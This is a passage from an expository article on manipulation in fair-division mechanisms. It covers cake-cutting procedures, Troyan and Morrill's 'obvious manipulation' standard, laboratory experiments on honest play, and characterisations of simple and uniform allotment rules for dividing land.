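| Peak at 0.3, reaching zero at 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
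| Peak at 0, reaching zero at 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

With the last report, Bob gets his entire tent if Alice's only marks are at the ends of the cake. But if she also has a mark at 0.5, he gets the middle of each half, and most of his tent lies between those pieces. He needs to know where her marks are to make this report safely.

The same lie works in larger groups. If everyone else's density falls steadily across the cake and person $n$'s tent fits inside the middle $1/n$ of it, that person can raise their value from $1/n$ to 1 by copying the others. This gives an incentive ratio of $n$, the worst possible for an envy-free rule that gives out the whole cake. As *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* points out, an honest person always gets at least $1/n$ under such a rule, so no lie can multiply their value by more than $n$.

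Alice gets the outer pieces, so hiding a peak would hurt her, but she can gain by lying about where her density reaches zero. Suppose her density really falls from 4 at the left end of the cake to 0 at the middle, while Bob's falls steadily across the whole cake. If she is honest, she gets a share worth 0.5 to her. If she claims that her density reaches zero only at the right end, she gets the first and last quarters of the cake, and the first quarter alone is worth 0.75 to her.

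Sharing each interval only among the people who value it doesn't prevent these lies. In the first example, both people value the whole cake, so Bob still gets 0.75 by copying Alice.

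## Which misreports would an ordinary participant notice?

Many of the profitable lies described so far depend on knowing what the others will report. Under leftmost leaves, where the person with the leftmost mark takes the cake up to that mark, Alice could gain or lose by moving her reported peak to the right, depending on where Bob's was. If she knows nothing about Bob, she can't tell which will happen. The economists Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a standard for people in her position, which requires only that a rule leave no lies they could easily recognise as worth telling.

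### Best cases and worst cases

A manipulation is a false report that beats the truth for at least one combination of the others' reports. Troyan and Morrill call it obvious if its best possible outcome is better than the best possible outcome of honesty, or if its worst possible outcome is better than the worst possible outcome of honesty. In the earlier notation, a manipulation $v_i'$ is obvious if at least one of these holds:

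$$\sup_{v_{-i}}V_i\big(M_i(v_i',v_{-i})\big)>\sup_{v_{-i}}V_i\big(M_i(v_i,v_{-i})\big),\qquad \inf_{v_{-i}}V_i\big(M_i(v_i',v_{-i})\big)>\inf_{v_{-i}}V_i\big(M_i(v_i,v_{-i})\big).$$

A rule with no obvious manipulations is called not obviously manipulable. To make the comparison, Alice only has to work out the best and worst outcomes that each of her own reports could lead to. This is easier than averaging over everything Bob might do, which would require her to guess how likely each of his reports is.

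Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler had earlier proposed comparing only worst cases. Cut-and-choose passes their test because an honest cutter is sure of half the cake, and any other cut could leave the cutter with less. It fails Troyan and Morrill's test, which also compares best cases, because an uneven cut could give the cutter more than half and an honest cut never does.

If an honest participant always receives exactly $1/n$ of the cake's value, any lie that can ever give them more is also an obvious manipulation, because it has a better best case than honesty does. Wang and Wu's procedure for tent-shaped densities has this property, so Bob's misreport, which hid his peak and raised his value from 0.5 to 0.75, is an obvious manipulation.

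### Leftmost leaves and the moving knife

In *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, Josué Ortega and Erel Segal-Halevi prove that leftmost leaves is both proportional and not obviously manipulable. Suppose there are two people, Alice's tent again peaks at 0.4 with a slope of 16, and Bob could have any valuation.

| Alice's mark | Her worst case | Her best case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | Almost 1 |
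| 0.4 (the truth) | 0.50 | Almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | Almost 1 |

The best case is the same in every row, because Bob might want only a sliver at the left end and leave with it. If Alice marks 0.3, the worst case is that her mark is the leftmost and she has to leave with too little. If she marks 0.5, the worst case is that Bob's mark is just to the left of hers and he takes most of what she wants.

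For larger groups, the same argument applies in each round. When $k$ people remain, an honest person marks off $1/k$ of the remaining value. If someone else leaves first, she values that person's piece at no more than $1/k$ of the remainder, so at least $(k-1)/k$ is left for $k-1$ people and her guarantee doesn't shrink. If she marks too far right, someone may leave with a piece she values at more than $1/k$ of the remainder, and she can't be sure of making up the loss later.

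The Dubins–Spanier moving knife gives the same divisions when everyone is honest, but it is obviously manipulable. When the knife reaches Alice's halfway point, she knows that Bob hasn't stopped it. If she is honest, she must now call "stop" and take exactly half, but she might get more by waiting. Playing step by step made it easier to see that honesty was safe under the uniform rule, whereas here each step gives Alice information that makes a lie look attractive.

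In the Banach–Knaster protocol, also known as last diminisher, the last person to trim has an even easier decision. Suppose Alice offers the piece from 0 to 0.5, which contains everything Bob wants, and his halfway point is 0.2. If he trims the piece to 0.2, he gets half of the cake's value, but if he trims off only a tiny sliver, he gets nearly all of it, because nobody is left to trim the piece further.

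Small changes to the questions matter too. In one variant of leftmost leaves, people mark off $1/n$ of the original cake in every round, instead of an equal share of what remains. Ortega and Segal-Halevi give an example with five people, one of whom values all parts of the cake equally. If someone else leaves with the first tenth, her honest answer in the next round is 0.3, which could leave her with only 0.2. But four people now share the remaining 0.9, so she can guarantee herself 0.225 by marking 0.325 and continuing in the same way.

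### How much the standard lets through

For rules that collect complete densities, proportionality is enough to ensure that no lie can improve Alice's worst case. The others might all report her true density, and the rule would then have to give each of them at least $1/n$ of the cake by her measure. That leaves her at most $1/n$, which she is already guaranteed if she is honest. Pareto efficiency ensures that no lie can improve her best case, because the others might want only a tiny part of the cake, and an honest Alice would then get nearly all the rest.

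The Nash-optimal rule and relative leximin are both proportional and efficient, so both pass the test. Bob's profitable exaggeration on the two-part cake under the Nash-optimal rule therefore isn't obvious, and it could backfire if Alice had some interest in the right part. The test doesn't distinguish between the two rules, although their incentives differ. Ortega and Segal-Halevi leave open whether any rule that passes can be envy-free and give everyone a connected piece.

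A lie can be free of risk without being obvious. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carl use leftmost leaves, and Alice values only three stretches, from 0 to 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1, at a third each. Her honest mark is 0.2, and if it is the leftmost, she leaves with a third. If she marks 0.4 instead, Bob might leave with the stretch from 0 to 0.3. He has taken a third of the value by her measure, so two-thirds remain for two people. If Carl then leaves with the stretch from 0.3 to 0.4, she gets her other two stretches, worth two-thirds.

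As long as she is honest in the next round, marking 0.4 never gets her less than marking 0.2. But both marks have a worst case of a third and a best case of almost the whole cake, so Troyan and Morrill's test doesn't detect the lie. Bu and colleagues use a stricter standard, proportional risk-averse truthfulness, which requires that any lie that could benefit the liar also risk leaving her with less than $1/n$. They prove that the leftmost-leaves procedure fails this standard.

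The result also depends on what Alice thinks is possible. If she knows that Bob's density is a tent with slope 16 that fits inside the cake, his mark must be between 0.25 and 0.75. The most she can get by being honest is then 0.92, when his mark is at 0.25. If she marks 0.7 and his mark is further right, she gets her whole tent, worth 1, so even this little knowledge about Bob makes the lie obvious.

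### What people did in the laboratory

Kyropoulou and colleagues tested several of these procedures at a university laboratory in July 2018. Each participant divided eight cakes, using a different procedure for each, with one, two or three other players. The others were computer programs that always cut honestly, though the participants didn't know this. Participants divided each cake seven times against the same opponents, and saw the opponents' valuations only in the last two rounds. A whole cake was worth 120 points, and participants earned £1 for every ten points in two randomly chosen rounds, plus £5 for taking part. The experimenters suggested the honest cut but explained that other cuts might earn more or less.

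The cutting data cover 133 people. For the procedures with three players, the results were:

| Procedure | Obviously manipulable | Honest play | Divisions that left the participant envious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfridge–Conway | Yes | 45% | 29% |
| Leftmost leaves | No | 40% | 64% |
| Last diminisher | Yes | 16% | 49% |

Across all procedures, Ortega and Segal-Halevi report that participants played honestly in 44% of cases without an obvious manipulation and 31% of cases with one. The difference is statistically significant, but Selfridge–Conway is an exception. An honest first cutter makes three equal pieces and can get at most two-thirds of the cake, while a dishonest one could put nearly all the value in one piece and hope to keep it. Yet people cut honestly under Selfridge–Conway at least as often as under leftmost leaves. Ortega and Segal-Halevi call this an open problem.

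Even the contrast between leftmost leaves and last diminisher is weaker evidence than it looks. In last diminisher, only someone who trims after seeing another person's cut can tell the obvious lie, but the participants always made the first cut. Against computer players that trimmed honestly, the same marks would have produced the same division under both procedures. Something else probably explains the gap, such as practice, since everyone played leftmost leaves first. The preprint abstract of *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* included a sentence crediting the theory with explaining the laboratory results, but the abstract published in 2022 omits it.

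Many of the lies did not raise the participants' scores. In the first round of leftmost leaves with three players, participants averaged 50 points, more than the 40 they would have earned by being honest. But with four players they averaged 23, when honesty would have earned them 30. In the cut-middle procedure, which cuts halfway between two people's marks, they averaged 81 instead of the 90 they would have earned honestly.

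Some participants ignored what they had just learned. If Alice's partner takes the right-hand piece, Alice gets the left one, and cutting further left next time can only shrink her piece. Only 32 of the 133 participants avoided such mistakes throughout cut-and-choose. Many seem to have followed a rule of thumb that had worked before, such as cutting slightly further right. People who overlook a sure loss are unlikely to compare best and worst cases carefully.

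A later version of the study (Kyropoulou et al., 2022) added an experiment in which 114 people divided cakes with one another instead of with computers. Across both experiments, people manipulated every procedure at least 40% of the time, and some up to 85%. Selfridge–Conway was the only procedure in which honest play was consistently more common than manipulation. In the two-person procedures, between 70% and 76% of participants made clearly harmful moves.

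These percentages depend on how one defines honesty. The first study counted a choice as honest if it earned within five points of what the honest cut would have earned. Only about 10% of choices were honest when judged by where people cut. The researchers also chose valuations that made lying worthwhile, kept the procedures in a fixed order, and labeled Selfridge–Conway "Super Fair" on screen. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often people would lie when dividing, for example, an inheritance, but they suggest that people will try lies that have no theoretical justification.

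### Simple rules for ideal amounts

When people report their ideal amount of a uniform good, many more rules meet the standard than are strategy-proof. An efficient rule gives an honest person exactly their ideal amount if the others happen to want the rest. No lie can have a better best case than that, so we only need to compare the worst cases of lying and honesty.

*Not obviously manipulable allotment rules*, by Pablo Arribillaga and Agustín Bonifacio, describes a family of "simple" rules that use an equal share as their benchmark. In a shortage, anyone who wants no more than an equal share gets their ideal amount, and everyone else gets an amount between an equal share and their ideal. In a surplus, anyone who wants at least an equal share gets their ideal amount, and everyone else again gets an amount between the two.

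Take the three gardeners who divide 1 hectare and want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. An equal share is a third, so Alice gets 0.2 and frees 0.133 hectares for Bob and Carl. Simple rules differ in how they divide this extra land:

| Rule | Alice | Bob | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Proportional simple | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Equal-distance simple | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
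| Ordinary proportional (not simple) | 0.143 | 0.357 | 0.500 |

The proportional simple rule divides the extra land in proportion to how far each person's ideal exceeds an equal share. The equal-distance simple rule leaves Bob and Carl equally far below their ideals, unless that would give either of them less than a third. Sequential allotment rules that start from equal shares are also simple.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio prove that simple rules are the only ones that are efficient, not obviously manipulable and own-peak-only (using only the ideal in a person's own report) and that meet the equal division guarantee. Under this guarantee, anyone who reports an equal share as their ideal gets it.

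Under the guarantee, anyone can be certain of getting a third by claiming to want exactly that. If Bob could get something worse than a third by reporting honestly, this claim would be an obvious manipulation. The rule uses only his ideal of 0.5, not how much he dislikes having too little or too much. To prevent the manipulation, it must therefore give him a share that every person with this ideal likes at least as much as a third, which means a share between a third and 0.5. For Alice, the range is from 0.2 to a third, and efficiency in a shortage rules out anything above 0.2.

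Conversely, no simple rule has an obvious manipulation. An honest report guarantees Bob at least a third. Whatever he reports, the others could make reports that leave him with exactly a third, so no lie has a better worst case than honesty.

He may still be able to gain by lying. Under the proportional simple rule, claiming to want the whole hectare raises his share from 0.375 to 0.419. But if Alice and Carl turned out to want nothing, he would have to take the whole hectare instead of the exactly 0.5 he would have received by reporting honestly.

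### The equal-distance rule

The ordinary equal-distance rule gives everyone a share that differs from their ideal by the same amount, except that nobody's share can fall below zero. It is efficient and own-peak-only, but it fails the test. Suppose Alice and Bob divide 1 hectare, and Alice's ideal is 1/3. If Bob's ideal is 0, there is a surplus of 2/3. Each gets 1/3 more than they want, so Alice ends up with 2/3. If she instead reports an ideal of 0, they both get 1/2, which is closer to her true ideal.

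To see whether the lie is obvious, we need her shares for Bob's other reports:

| Bob's reported ideal | Alice's share if she reports 1/3 (the truth) | Alice's share if she reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 |

If she lies, she gets at most 1/2 and might get nothing. Arribillaga and Bonifacio therefore assume that she likes 0 at least as much as 1/2. Her worst outcome from lying is then 1/2, while her worst outcome from honesty is 2/3, so the lie is obvious. The lie would not be obvious if getting nothing were her least preferred outcome, but a rule fails the test if even one permitted preference gives someone an obvious manipulation. The same example rules out the ordinary proportional rule, under which an honest Alice might have to take the whole hectare.

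### Peak responsiveness and own-peak monotonicity

A rule is peak responsive if a person with a higher ideal always gets at least as much as a person with a lower one:

$$p_i\le p_j\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_i\le x_j.$$

This condition compares two people's shares in the same division, while own-peak monotonicity compares one person's shares before and after they change their report. A sequential priority rule satisfies only own-peak monotonicity. If Alice, Bob and Carl choose in that order, Bob gets 0.5 and Carl gets 0.3, even though Carl wants more than Bob. But nobody's share falls when they raise their own report.

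A rule can also satisfy only the first. One example follows the uniform rule except when the three reports are exactly 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, in which case it gives the gardeners 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45. If Bob raises his report from 0.5 to 0.6, his share falls from 0.4 to 0.35. The rule is still peak responsive, because Carl gets more than Bob. It is also simple, and therefore not obviously manipulable. So strategy-proofness makes a rule based on the ideals own-peak monotone, but the absence of obvious manipulations doesn't.

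In the characterisation of simple rules, peak responsiveness can replace the equal division guarantee. Under a peak-responsive rule, someone who reports a higher ideal than everyone else always gets at least an equal share. If a person who wanted exactly an equal share could get less, they could prevent this by exaggerating their ideal. A rule without obvious manipulations must therefore give them the equal share they want. This leaves the simple rules that are also peak responsive, including the three in the gardeners' table.

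### Consistency brings back the uniform rule

*Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) adds consistency, which requires that if some people leave with their shares, the rule still gives the others the same amounts. The uniform rule is the only consistent and efficient rule that meets the equal division guarantee and has no obvious manipulations. The proof doesn't assume that the rule is own-peak-only.

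In the gardeners example, suppose Alice leaves with 0.2 hectares. Bob and Carl must now divide 0.8, so an equal share is 0.4, and both want more. Either of them could claim to want exactly 0.4 and be sure of getting it. If one of them got less by reporting honestly, that claim would be an obvious manipulation, so a rule that isn't obviously manipulable must give each of them 0.4. If the rule is also consistent, it must have given them 0.4 each while Alice was present. The proportional simple rule gave them 0.375 and 0.425, so it isn't consistent.

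The harder step is to show that Alice gets her full 0.2. Suppose she got only 0.1. Now add nine newcomers who each want 0.15 hectares, along with 0.15 hectares of land for each. Twelve people now divide 2.35 hectares, so an equal share is about 0.196. Suppose also that each newcomer prefers 0.196 to anything below 0.15. Then each must get exactly 0.15, because otherwise claiming an equal share would be an obvious manipulation. That leaves 1 hectare for the original three, so by consistency Alice still gets 0.1. But she could now claim 0.196 and be certain of getting it, which is much closer to what she wants.

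### When people need only have a best amount

Single-peaked preferences exclude some ordinary cases. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, from December 2025, gives the example of a farmer who loses a water subsidy if their allocation falls within a certain band. The farmer would be better off with slightly less water, which keeps the subsidy, or slightly more, which brings economies of scale. The paper requires only that each person have one best amount.

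This is enough to make the equal division guarantee incompatible with efficiency for any rule that is own-peak-only and not obviously manipulable. Suppose Bob's ideal is 0.5 and the rule could give him 0.4. He might like 0.4 less than a third, since his satisfaction no longer has to rise steadily towards his ideal. Claiming a third would then be an obvious manipulation. The same argument applies to every amount except his ideal and an equal share, so the rule can give him only one of those two amounts.

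Dropping the guarantee doesn't help much. With two people, every efficient, own-peak-only rule without obvious manipulations has a dictator, who always gets their ideal. The proof first shows that at least one person must get their ideal in every division. If neither did, we could suppose that Bob preferred what remained after Alice took her ideal to his own share. Since the rule uses only his ideal, the division would stay the same, and both people could do better. The proof then uses obvious manipulations to show that the same person must get their ideal every time.

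With three or more people, every efficient and own-peak-only rule is "bossy", meaning that someone can change another person's share without changing their own. These results hold even if some preferences are ruled out, as long as, for any two amounts, somebody might like one best and the other least.

The paper then replaces efficiency with unanimity, which requires only that everyone get their ideal when the ideals add up exactly to the total. Together with the equal division guarantee and the other two conditions, this leaves a family of "agreeable" rules. Such a rule selects a group whose ideals add up exactly to its members' combined equal shares, then gives those members their ideals and everyone else an equal share. For example, if three people divide 3 hectares and want 0.6, 1.4 and 2, the rule can give the first two their ideals, which add up to 2, and the third gets 1. For the gardeners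 who want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 of a single hectare, no such group exists, so every agreeable rule gives each of them a third.
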